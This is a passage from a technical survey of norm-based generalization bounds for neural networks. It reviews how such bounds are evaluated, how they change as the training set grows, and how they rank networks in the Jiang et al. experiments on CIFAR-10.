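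| Network | Weight-norm product ρ | Bound | Gap in ramp loss | Bound divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| B | 39 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| C | 49 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| D | 59 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |

The bound holds in every row and is not vacuous, but it ranks all six pairs of networks in the wrong order. Anyone who used it to choose the network with the smallest gap would choose A, which has the largest.

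### The exponents

The fourth reading turns the bound into an equation. If the gap is proportional to the norm product and to the loss, and inversely proportional to √N, then

$$\log(\text{gap}) = a + b\log\rho + c\log(\text{loss}) - d\log N, \qquad b=c=1,\quad d=\tfrac12$$

If b = 1, doubling ρ doubles the gap, and if d = ½, using four times as many examples halves it. The constant a absorbs any slack in the proof. To test these predictions, an experimenter trains many networks, measures the four quantities and estimates the coefficients by regression. This works only if ρ, the loss and N do not all vary together. In the invented table, ρ roughly doubles from A to D while the gap falls to a quarter, which corresponds to a b of about −2.

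Whether the bound predicts b = c = 1 depends on where the ceiling M comes from and what "loss" means. In its general form the bound is a sum, c₁ρ/√N + c₂M/√N, so its logarithm does not split into separate terms for ρ and M. If the ρ term makes up 90% of the total, a 1% increase in ρ raises the bound by 0.9% and a 1% increase in M raises it by 0.1%, so the two exponents add up to 1, not 2. Both exponents equal 1 if the ceiling comes from the norms, as in the earlier five-layer calculation with the logistic loss, and if "loss" means the scale of the loss function, because tripling every possible loss then triples the whole bound. No theorem implies c = 1 if a tester uses the average or maximum training loss instead.

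A theorem also doesn't guarantee that b = 1 or d = ½ for the gap. If the bound is 1,000 times the gap and ρ stays fixed, the gap could remain constant until N had grown a millionfold without violating the bound, because the bound shrinks only as 1/√N.

The theorem also has to hold for every source of data, and the worst source may differ at each N. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, discuss a point that Bousquet and colleagues made about bounds based on the VC dimension. Such a bound follows the envelope of many learning curves, which plot error against N, and the envelope can have quite a different shape from any one curve. Suppose that problem k has a gap of e^(−N/k)/√k. At any given N, the largest gap belongs to the problem with k = 2N and equals about 0.43/√N. The best possible bound for the whole family therefore falls like 1/√N, even though the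 gap for each problem shrinks exponentially.

Different theorems can give different exponents for the same network. Valle-Pérez and Louis write the general bound as a capacity divided by N^α, where α is usually 1 in theorems that assume a perfect fit to the training data. The optimistic rate of Srebro and colleagues, ρ²/N at zero training loss, has b = 2 and d = 1. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, measured learning curves often follow a power law, but the exponent depends mainly on the data set and is often well below 1. No single value of d can therefore be right for all data.

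### What researchers have asked of a bound

Most published lists of requirements for a measure go well beyond validity. In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues wanted a measure to differ between true and random labels, to fall when extra hidden units improve generalization, and to be lower, among networks with zero training error, for those that generalize better. They expected the required capacity to grow almost in proportion to N on random labels, where every new example must be memorized, and only slowly on true labels. They described capacity as a very crude yardstick, suitable for trends but not for numerical values, which amounts to claiming the third reading without the second.

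Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) list five criteria in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, and Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven. Most of these criteria correspond to one of the four readings.

| Subject | Nagarajan and Kolter | Valle-Pérez and Louis | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Applies to the network as SGD leaves it, without modification | Comes with a theorem whose assumptions hold | Never exceeded |
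| Size | Small, ideally below 1 | Below 1 and near the true error | Close |
| Architecture | Same dependence on width and depth as the gap | Captures differences between architectures | Ranking |
| Training method | – | Captures differences between optimizers and their settings | Ranking |
| Data | Rises with the share of random labels | Rises with the difficulty of the data, including corrupted labels | Ranking |
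| Training-set size | Falls at the same rate as the gap | Follows the same trend as the true error | Exponents |
| Cost | – | Efficient to compute | – |

Nagarajan and Kolter thought that earlier work had largely overlooked the requirement on training-set size, N. A bound that counts weights at least falls as N grows, because the count does not depend on the data. Norms measured after training can grow with N, and if the norms in the numerator grow faster than √N, the bound rises. In 2019 they knew of no bound that satisfied all four of their other criteria at once.

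### Choices that change the result

Two testers can take the same theorem and the same networks and still disagree, because the theorem leaves several measurements open.

The norm is the most obvious of these, but how a bound combines the layers matters as much. Suppose one network has five layers of norm 3 and another has ten layers of norm 2. The product of the squared norms is 59,049 for the shallow network and 1,048,576 for the deep one. Rebalancing the layers to equal norms and adding up the squares reverses the order, giving 45 for the shallow network and 40 for the deep one. The two formulas always rank networks of equal depth in the same order. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested both with Frobenius norms on 2,187 convolutional networks. When only depth varied, agreement with the gap was −0.91 for the product and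 +0.91 for the sum, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Rescaling ReLU layers against each other changes the length of the weight vector but not the network's function. The path norm also stays the same. It is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output, squaring these products, adding them up and taking the square root. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, still include the length of the weight vector among their measures because it can work well within a single training regime, such as SGD with weight decay.

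Studies also differ in how they measure the gap. Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues measure it in error, while Cheng and colleagues measure it in loss. Once networks fit all their training examples, their training error is zero, so ranking them by the gap in error is the same as ranking them by test error. The gap in cross-entropy can keep growing after that point. The choice of measure also affects the role of the margin. A bound on error needs the margin to offset any rescaling of the weights, but cross-entropy itself depends on the scale of the scores, and Neyshabur and colleagues note that a guarantee for cross-entropy doesn't need the margin.

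A bound that includes the margin needs one value of γ for the whole training set. The smallest margin is determined by a single example and depends on the sample size. If 999 examples have margins of about 10 and one has a margin of 0.1, using the minimum makes the complexity term 100 times larger than using a typical value. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore used the 5th percentile, and found that any percentile between 0.1 and 10 gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues used the 10th percentile, with which the training ramp loss in the bound can be as high as 0.1.

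A network's norms depend on when training stops. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the scores go to infinity, so training a network further after it fits its data increases the norms. A raw norm then mostly reflects the length of the run, and Neyshabur and colleagues call comparisons of such norms between optimizers meaningless. Zhang and Louis tracked the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each weight, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and kept rising after the network had fitted every example. With SGD plus momentum at the same learning rate, it stayed near 500 and slowly declined, although the test errors were similar.

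Jiang and colleagues stopped every run at a training cross-entropy of 0.01 and discarded the fewer than 5% of networks that never reached it. If they had trained every network for a fixed number of steps instead, the faster optimizers would have reached a lower training loss, and that loss alone might have predicted the gap. They also trained without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), because many networks could not reach the target with it.

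Batch normalization creates a different problem, because it makes the raw weights almost useless for measuring the size of the function. It rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. If the weights before it grow tenfold, it divides by ten and the output stays the same. After training, the rescaling uses fixed numbers, so both Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues multiplied them into the preceding layer's weights before computing any norm. For networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of their weights, Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a constant learning rate and constant weight decay computes the same function at every step as a matched run with an exponentially growing learning rate. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ between two such runs by orders of magnitude.

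Finally, a convolution slides one small filter across an image, which is equivalent to multiplying the image by a large matrix containing many copies of the filter. A layer's norm depends on whether it is computed from the filter or the matrix. On a 32 × 32 image that wraps around at the edges, each filter weight appears 1,024 times in the matrix, so the matrix has 32 times the Frobenius norm of the filter. Over five such layers, the product of the matrix norms is 32⁵, or about 34 million, times the product of the filter norms. This factor cancels when all the networks compared have the same depth and image sizes, but not when depth varies. The spectral norm also depends on the choice. A 3 × 3 averaging filter, written as a single row of nine entries of 1/9, has a spectral norm of 1/3, while the full matrix has a spectral norm of 1 because averaging leaves a uniform image unchanged. Jiang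 and colleagues use the filter for the Frobenius norm and the full matrix for the spectral norm, which they compute exactly with a Fourier transform. Dziugaite and colleagues obtained much the same findings with an approximate spectral norm as with the exact one.

### Scoring a ranking

Kendall's τ compares how a measure and the gap rank a set of networks. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. τ is the average score over all pairs. It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for unrelated quantities, and −1 for the four invented networks.

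A measure can reach a respectable τ by tracking a single influential setting. Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They then considered a measure that depends only on depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. On their networks it would reach τ = 0.362, close to the path norm's 0.373. Two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth, and the measure has to order only about 77% of those correctly to get this score. This is easy because deeper networks in the experiment mostly had smaller gaps.

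Their remedy, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in a single setting. For batch size, say, one takes three networks with different batch sizes and everything else equal, computes τ within this group, and averages over all 729 such groups to get ψ for batch size. Then

$$\Psi=\frac{1}{7}\,(\psi_{\text{batch size}}+\psi_{\text{dropout}}+\cdots+\psi_{\text{width}})$$

The depth-only measure scores well on depth and about zero on the other six settings, so its Ψ cannot be much above 1/7, or 0.14. Jiang and colleagues report 0.11. The path norm's Ψ is 0.311, so the two measures are very different even though their τ values are close.

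A Ψ of 1 is an unrealistic target because some settings barely change the gap. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues computed Ψ for the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and got only 0.487.

Even a good Ψ leaves open whether the measure has anything to do with the gap. Raising the learning rate might lower the norm and, by a separate route, lower the gap. The conditional-independence test of Jiang and colleagues looks for such common causes. For a pair of networks, let V_μ be the sign of the difference in the measure and V_g the sign of the difference in the gap. Let U_S stand for the values that both networks have for a set S of at most two settings. The score is

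$$K(\mu)=\min_{|S|\le 2}\ \frac{I(V_\mu;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)}$$

H is the uncertainty about which gap is larger once U_S is known, and I is the part of that uncertainty that V_μ removes. K therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and the minimum selects the settings that best explain away the association. The depth-only measure gets 0 because it adds no information once both depths are known.

K ignores direction, so a bound that ranks every pair backwards gets the same K as one that ranks every pair correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues add the more basic objection that three or more settings may jointly drive both the measure and the gap, which conditioning on two of them will not always reveal. Conditioning on all seven does not work either, because it leaves no uncertainty for the measure to remove.

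Their main quarrel, though, is with averages, which can hide a complete failure in one corner of the experiment. They want to judge a theory by its worst case. Each comparison involves two configurations that differ in one setting, such as depth 2 against depth 3, with ten networks trained from different random seeds for each. The sign-error of the comparison e is the probability, over the seeds, that the measure and the gap put the two networks in opposite orders. The robust sign-error is the largest of these:

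$$\max_{e}\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\,1-\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta\,\text{gap})\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta\,\text{measure})\,\big]$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two networks. A robust sign-error of 0.5 means that the measure does no better than chance in its worst comparison, and 1 means that it is always wrong there. A measure that is always right in 99 comparisons and always wrong in one has an average sign-error of 0.01 and a robust sign-error of 1. This seems harsh for anyone who only wants a rough guide, and Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that the right summary of performance depends on the application.

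Noise can also easily distort a worst case, because experimenters only estimate the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore drop pairs of networks whose gaps are too close to order reliably. With their 10,000 test images, that means dropping pairs whose gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 remained.

A drawback of the filter is that it discards cases in which the measure changes but the gap does not. Zhang and Louis propose an audit for these cases, which changes one training setting that barely affects the test error and checks whether the measure's value and trend also barely change. No ranking score can detect this kind of failure, because there is no correct order to compare with.

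All these scores also require a single number per network, but the bound has two terms whose constants nobody knows precisely. Cheng and colleagues devised a score for two quantities. They apply it to complexity and sharpness, the sensitivity of the training loss to small changes in the weights, but it would also work for ρ and the loss ceiling M. If one of two networks with the same N has both the smaller ρ and the smaller M, its bound is smaller for any positive c₁ and c₂, and its gap should be smaller too. Their score, the Pareto contradiction rate, is the share of such pairs in which that network has the larger gap. Pairs in which one network has the smaller ρ and the other the smaller M do not count, because the order of their bounds would depend on the constants.

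## Does the bound track the gap when only the training set grows?

The simplest test of a bound's exponents is to train the same network on larger and larger training sets. Depth, width and input length stay fixed, so the bound should fall as 1/√N, where N is the training set size, unless the norms of the weights change. Nagarajan and Kolter ran this test in 2019 and found that the norms grew fast enough to make the bound increase with N.

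### Five-layer networks on MNIST

They trained fully connected networks, with five layers and 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They minimized the cross-entropy using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. Each run stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so γ = 10 suits every network and the training term of the bound is at most 0.01. They tracked the test error instead of the gap in error, but the two differ by at most one percentage point because the training error is at most 1% under this stopping rule.

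The paper evaluates the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayesian bound with the spectral product. Both versions measure how far each weight matrix W_l has moved from its random starting value Z_l. Apart from logarithms and quantities that stay fixed in this experiment, the PAC-Bayesian bound is then the spectral product over √N times a distance factor:

$$ \sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l-Z_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_\sigma^2}}$$

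| Quantity | Growth with N | Factor for 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | N^(−0.43) | 0.30 |
| √N | N^0.5 | 4 |
| Product of spectral norms | about N | 16 |
| Distance of the weights from initialization | at least N^0.4 | 3.0 |
| Both bounds | at least N^0.68 | 6.6 |

The product of spectral norms alone outgrows the √N in the denominator, rising 16-fold while √N rises fourfold. A rough calculation also gives an exponent for the whole bound. If all five layers contribute equally to the growth of the product, each spectral norm grows like N^0.2. The distance factor, a distance divided by a spectral norm, then grows like N^(0.4 − 0.2). The total exponent is 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, close to the measured 0.68, although the real growth was uneven and strongest in the first layer. For the bound to fall as fast as the test error, the whole numerator could have grown no faster than N^0.07.

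The bounds stay above the error throughout, so the results are consistent with the theorems. They contradict the fourth reading, in which the gap is proportional to ρ/√N. With b = 1 and d = ½, the gap should have grown like N^0.5. Since ρ grew in proportion to N, the data determine only the difference b − d, which is −0.43 if we leave the loss aside. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment which of the two exponents is wrong. The data would fit b = 0.07 with d = ½, or b = 1 with d = 1.43.

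A bound based only on the number of weights gets closer to the observed rate, with an exponent of −0.5, but so does any other quantity that does not depend on the data.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the two solutions also grew with N. It grew about as fast when both networks saw the same examples in a different order. Measuring distances from a typical trained network instead of from the initialization is therefore unlikely to repair the bounds, since networks trained on different samples don't end up close together. Every network on the straight line between two solutions from independent samples had the same test error as the solutions themselves, so much of the extra distance the weights move with more data doesn't affect the error.

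### Other margins, losses and batch sizes

An appendix repeats the experiment with one setting changed at a time.

| Change from the main experiment | Exponent of the bounds | Exponent of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | −0.43 |
| γ set to the median margin | 0.48 | −0.43 |
| Width 128 | 0.94 | – |
| Width 2,000 | 0.79 | – |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.066 | −0.35 |
| Batch size 32 | −0.23 | −0.44 |

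The median margin rose like N^0.2, so using it as γ in place of 10 lowers the exponent from 0.68 to 0.48. The bounds still rise with N, and half the training examples now have margins below γ, which adds 0.5 to the bound on the test error on top of the complexity term.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a third bound on the network with one hidden layer, the depth it was designed for. This bound has one term with norms and another of order √(h/N), where h is the width. They plotted only the first, since the second falls like 1/√N regardless of the weights. With 50,000 hidden units and 50,000 examples, though, the second term is already about 1, ignoring constants. For all three bounds, the terms with norms stayed nearly flat as the training set grew.

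The norms also grow with the training set under squared loss, though more slowly than under cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can always be lowered by making the scores larger, so the growth seen with it might be an artefact of where training stops, whereas squared loss has fixed target scores of 0 and 1. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks to an average squared loss of 0.05, the distance from initialization grew like N^0.35 and the spectral product like N^0.315 from about 2,000 examples on. The test loss fell like N^(−0.38). They give no exponent for the bounds in this case, but the rough calculation above gives about 0.1, which means the bounds are close to flat.

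Frobenius norms are less sensitive to the number of examples when the training set is small. In a network of width 256, the length of the whole weight vector began to grow clearly only above 8,192 examples, where it grew as N^0.42. The random initial weights probably make up most of this length until training has moved the weights far enough.

The result depends most on batch size. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as N grew, but only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. With N fixed at 16,384, switching from large batches to small ones raised the bounds about a hundredfold, while the test error fell slightly. At batch size 1, raising the bounds a hundredfold by adding data would require nearly 900 times as many examples.

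Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the effect to noise. An update based on one example reflects the peculiarities of that example, and averaging over 32 cancels much of this, so the weights wander less. The number of updates cannot explain the rise alone, because with batches of 32 the updates per pass also grow in proportion to N, and there the bounds fall. It may contribute, since a random walk of N steps covers a distance of about √N, not far from the measured N^0.4.

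Nagarajan (2021) repeats these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. Nagarajan concedes that the bounds might behave better in many settings, but takes the severe failures as a sign of a fundamental flaw. That conclusion seems half right. The most striking result, a bound that rises with more data, comes from training with a batch size of 1, which is unusual in practice. The milder result, a bound that falls too slowly, holds for both batch sizes and for the shallow network.

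The thesis also tests an explanation based on the margins. A network might have a simple boundary between the classes but raise its scores in a tiny neighbourhood of each training example. Training margins would then exceed test margins by some constant Δ. The Rademacher argument also bounds this difference, so the complexity term could never drop below Δ/γ, however large N became. But in the experiment, the difference between the average margins fell like N^(−0.33) and was far below 10 for large N, so such bumps are not the main cause. Even so, with γ fixed at 10, no bound of this type can fall faster than the margin difference, which falls more slowly than the error.

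Nagarajan and Kolter went on to blame uniform convergence itself, and proved that it fails in some constructed examples.

### Noisy labels and kernel norms

Noise in the labels can inflate a norm as well as noise in the updates. The evidence comes from kernel machines, which predict with a weighted sum of similarity functions, one centred on each training example. Such a machine is equivalent to a linear predictor with infinitely many features, and its norm is the length of that predictor's weight vector. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, considered functions f that classify every training example correctly, a fixed share of them with some minimum margin. For Gaussian similarity functions, inputs with d coordinates, and labels that the inputs do not fully determine, they proved that with high probability

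$$\|f\| \;>\; A\,e^{B N^{1/d}}$$

for some positive constants A and B.

The proof uses a generalization bound to derive a lower bound on the norm of f. If f had a small norm, its test loss would be close to its training loss, which is zero. But no function can have a test loss near zero when the labels are noisy, so the norm must be large. The complexity of the class of functions with norm at most R grows only like (ln R)^d, and it must reach a fixed multiple of N before the class can fit the noise, so ln R must grow at least like N^(1/d). Most bounds for kernel machines contain a power of the norm divided by a power of N, so they go to infinity as N grows.

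For realistic inputs, the formula implies less growth than it appears to. With 50 coordinates, going from a thousand examples to a million raises N^(1/d) only from 1.15 to 1.32. Stronger evidence comes from experiments. Belkin and colleagues generated two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions and randomized 1% of the labels. The norm rose more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at about 1%, which they give as the best achievable level. When the two classes overlapped, extra label noise hardly changed the norm. On MNIST, as with the separated classes, 1% label noise raised the norm considerably.

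Their theorem requires label noise, and they leave open how fast the norms grow without it. Norms grew with N in Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, which had no added label noise, so they can grow for other reasons too.

### Changing the optimizer and the learning rate

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis plotted several measures against N for larger convolutional networks and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate between plots. Each measure includes division by √N, so if the norm stayed constant, the measure would fall 22-fold as N grew from 100 to 50,000.

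For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, the path norm behaved very differently in three runs with similar test errors:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm over √N at small N | Trend as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | non-monotonic |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

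A 10,000-fold fall is far more than √N can account for. In the third run the path norm itself must have shrunk about 450-fold as the data grew, whereas the spectral product on MNIST grew. Dividing by the margin did not help, since under SGD it lowered the curve about tenfold without changing its direction.

The distance from initialization in the Frobenius norm varied just as much. For ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, a learning rate of 0.001 gave a broad plateau and then a collapse, while 0.01 gave a smooth decline. For DenseNet-121, a deeper convolutional network, trained on FashionMNIST at a learning rate of 0.01, Adam gave a U-shaped curve, while SGD gave an almost straight decline on logarithmic axes. In each comparison, the two settings had similar test accuracy.

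Distances in the spectral norm followed the same pattern. With ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST and a learning rate of 0.01, the curve fell and then rose under Adam, but fell steadily under SGD. With DenseNet-121 and Adam, the curve rose sharply at the end when the learning rate was 0.001, but fell throughout when it was 0.01. Only the weight count, which training does not change, gave practically the same curve every time.

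The path-norm runs had no early stopping, so their curves may partly reflect how long each network kept training after it had fitted its data. The margin rule of Nagarajan and Kolter avoids this problem. A second experiment by Zhang and Louis is also less affected by it. They trained networks with seven learning rates, two optimizers and eight random seeds, and stopped each run either at 100% training accuracy or at a training cross-entropy of 0.01. They then compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and data whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The path norms in a pair typically differed by a factor of 2.9. For 1/√N to change by that factor, the training set would have to grow more than eightfold.

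The typical factor for the product of spectral norms was about 10²⁸, mostly because a modest difference in each layer compounds over 50 or 120 layers. But even for a small network on CIFAR-10, the factor was 38, which corresponds to about 1,400 times as much data.

A defender of the norms can argue that optimizers select different functions and that a good measure should register the difference. Zhang and Louis agree when the test error also changes, but they object to measures that change by orders of magnitude while the error stays the same. The defender's argument partly answers a demand for perfect stability, since a bound may be looser for one network than for another. It does not support the fourth reading, in which equal gaps at equal N require equal norm products.

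One PAC-Bayesian measure, based mainly on the length of the weight vector, responded less to the training settings but still missed the differences in test error between data sets. Zhang and Louis computed it for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and its curves against training set size were nearly identical. The test error fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10. A measure with the same slope for every data set can match the slope of the error on at most one of them.

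### A linear model in which the preferred solution decides

*Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) helps explain why the optimizer can affect how a norm changes with N, using a case simple enough to derive exact exponents. The model is a linear predictor with more weights than training examples. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the labels depend on some of the inputs plus noise. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which one is found.

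The theory represents this preference by a number p between 1 and 2. Training picks the perfect fit with the smallest ℓp norm, where

$$\|w\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

A p near 1 favours a few large weights, and p = 2 favours many small ones. Whoever evaluates a bound then chooses an r between 1 and p and measures the solution's ℓr norm. The question is how the ℓr norm changes with N.

The proof approximates the size of each weight by a power of that input's correlation with the labels y:

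$$|w_i| \;\propto\; \Big|\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{ji}\,y_j\Big|^{1/(p-1)}$$

For an input that matters, the terms of the sum reinforce each other and the sum grows like N. For an irrelevant input the terms have random signs, so the sum is a random walk and grows only like √N. Relative to a relevant weight, a single irrelevant weight therefore shrinks like N^(−1/(2(p − 1))). The theory also lets the total number of weights grow in proportion to N, so the irrelevant weights become more numerous as they become smaller. Their joint contribution to the ℓr norm grows like

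$$N^{\frac1r-\frac{1}{2(p-1)}}$$

If r is below 2(p − 1), the exponent is positive and the norm keeps growing. If r is above that threshold, the irrelevant weights fade and the norm levels off at a value set by the relevant ones.

The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, grows like N^0.44 if training is biased toward p = 1.9, where the threshold is 1.8. It levels off if training is biased toward p = 1.1, where the threshold is 0.2. The choice of norm matters just as much, since the ℓ1.9 norm levels off even at p = 1.9.

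These exponents apply only above a certain training-set size, which depends on the data. Below that size, the irrelevant weights dominate the solution, and in simulations with 50,000 weights the norms grew roughly like √N, just enough to cancel the √N in a bound. With one relevant input and p = 1.5, the exponents began to apply at about 1,400 examples. With 50 relevant inputs they began to apply later, and with p = 1.9 they did not apply within the range tested.

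Zhang and Louis then trained diagonal linear networks, in which the preference for certain solutions comes from gradient descent itself. The weight matrices in these networks are zero off the diagonal, so each input has its own chain of weights. Small initial weights lead to solutions like those for p near 1, and larger initial weights to solutions like those for p near 2. The norms again rose or levelled off as the theory predicts for the matching p.

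The learning rate also made a difference, but only with noisy labels. At a rate of 0.001 and the highest noise level, the ℓ1.1 norm rose for a while and then approached a plateau. At a rate of 0.1, it grew over the whole range of N. Zhang and Louis suggest that large steps and noisy gradients together act like a temperature, which spreads weight onto irrelevant inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter give a similar explanation for small batches, where noisier updates also went with faster-growing norms.

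It is uncertain how much of this carries over to deep networks, and Zhang and Louis present the link to ResNet-50 as an analogy. The proof covers linear predictors with Gaussian inputs and squared loss. The case where the norm grows depends on a supply of irrelevant weights that increases with N, which a network of fixed size lacks. The proof also predicts norms that grow or level off, so it does not explain a path norm that shrinks 450-fold. Still, in deep networks too, the same norm on the same data set could have opposite trends under two training methods that generalize equally well.

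Whether the bound rises or falls as the training set grows therefore depends mostly on the training recipe. On MNIST, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed the exponent of the bounds from 0.68 to −0.23, while the exponent of the test error only moved from −0.43 to −0.44. On FashionMNIST, the path norm declined steadily under SGD but changed direction under Adam. A rising bound under one recipe does not show that norm-based bounds always rise with more data, and a falling one is weak evidence that they track the gap. In both studies, the rate was wrong even where the direction was right, with the bounds on MNIST falling too slowly with batches of 32 and the path norm of ResNet-50 falling too fast under SGD.

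## Does the bound rank networks correctly when architecture and training settings change?

A bound can change at the wrong rate as the number of training examples N grows and still rank networks correctly. To test the ranking, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, varying the architecture and training settings but keeping N fixed. They then compared about 40 measures with the generalization gap. A bound based on spectral norms put about three-quarters of all pairs of networks in the wrong order. Because N was fixed, the experiment did not test the factor 1/√N.

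### Seven settings with three values each

The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers each, and were 192, 384 or 768 channels wide. Dropout switched off none, a quarter or half of the units, and each batch had 32, 64 or 128 images. The optimizers were SGD with momentum, Adam and RMSProp (which, like Adam, adapts its step sizes), each with its own three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. Training stopped at a cross-entropy of about 0.01. By then nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, but their generalization gaps still differed widely.

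The table gives Kendall's τ over all pairs, the average Ψ, and the score for each setting when only that setting changes.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth | Dropout | Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size | Optimizer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.30 | 0.12 | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
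| Distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.72 | −0.67 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The spectral bound multiplies the layers' squared spectral norms, corrects for the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm in each layer, and divides by the squared margin. The parameter norm is the sum of all squared weights. The sharpness measure depends on how far one can perturb every weight, relative to its size, before the training error reaches 10%.

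A τ of −0.537 for the spectral bound means that in 77% of pairs the network with the larger bound had the smaller generalization gap. With its sign reversed, the bound would have a τ of 0.537, higher than the best sharpness measure's 0.484. The negative correlation contradicts the third reading of the bound, but not the theorem.

The result held across five repetitions, which gave an average τ of −0.535 with a standard deviation of about 0.001. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, τ was −0.616 for the spectral bound and 0.563 for the path norm.

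When dropout varied, most of the norms ranked the networks in the wrong order. More dropout usually meant a smaller gap, but it also meant larger weights and a greater distance from the initialization. One likely reason is that networks with more dropout needed more training steps to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and so away from their initial values, so Jiang and colleagues considered whether it might explain the poor score of the distance. The score stayed negative among networks trained without weight decay.

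### Depth and the product of norms

In this experiment, deeper networks almost always had a smaller generalization gap, but the spectral bound almost always grew with depth. The bound's depth score was −0.908, nearly the same as the −0.909 for a simple count of the weights, which always increases when layers are added.

This is hard to avoid when the norms of all the layers are multiplied together. Counting the output layer, the networks have 7, 13 or 25 layers. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the squared products would be about 16,000, 67 million and 10¹⁵. The deepest network would need a norm of 1.21 in every layer to match the shallowest. By comparison, raising every norm in the seven-layer network by 10% multiplies its squared product by only 3.8.

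Depth also accounts for most of the information the spectral bound gives about the gap, whether a larger bound goes with a larger or a smaller gap. Knowing which of two networks has the larger bound removes about 22% of the uncertainty about which has the larger gap, but only 8% once the depth of both networks is known.

The rebalanced sum of squared norms described earlier avoids this growth. For Frobenius norms, it raises τ from −0.297 to 0.418 and Ψ from 0.117 to 0.378, which is better than the path norm. But the theorems contain the product, so the bound itself does not rank networks any better. For spectral norms, the rebalanced sum gives a τ of 0.102 and leaves Ψ at −0.223, because it changes only the depth score and the spectral norms also score badly on the other six settings.

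### Spectral and Frobenius norms disagree

At equal depth, networks with a larger generalization gap tend to have a smaller product of spectral norms but a larger product of Frobenius norms. The average of the six scores other than the one for depth is −0.41 for the spectral product and 0.29 for the Frobenius product.

The results for learning rate may help explain why. Higher learning rates usually went with smaller gaps. They also went with larger spectral products but smaller Frobenius products, which suggests that the stretching by the weight matrices was concentrated in fewer directions. The squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm roughly counts those directions. Summed over the layers, this ratio scores 0.744 on learning rate, 0.665 on weight decay and 0.563 on batch size.

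The spectral bound therefore multiplies a ratio that ranks learning rates well by a spectral product that ranks them backwards. The spectral product evidently varies more, because the whole bound scores −0.665. This pattern gives some support to the rank-based bounds of Ledent and colleagues, which reduce the product's influence and are smaller when rank is low, but the experiment predates those bounds by six years. The ratio also ranks networks of different depths backwards, scoring −0.898, because it is summed over more layers in a deeper network.

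### Could cross-entropy have caused the reversal?

Galanti and colleagues defend the norms. They argue that under cross-entropy the weights grow after a network has fitted its data, and that this growth can explain the negative correlation Jiang and colleagues found.

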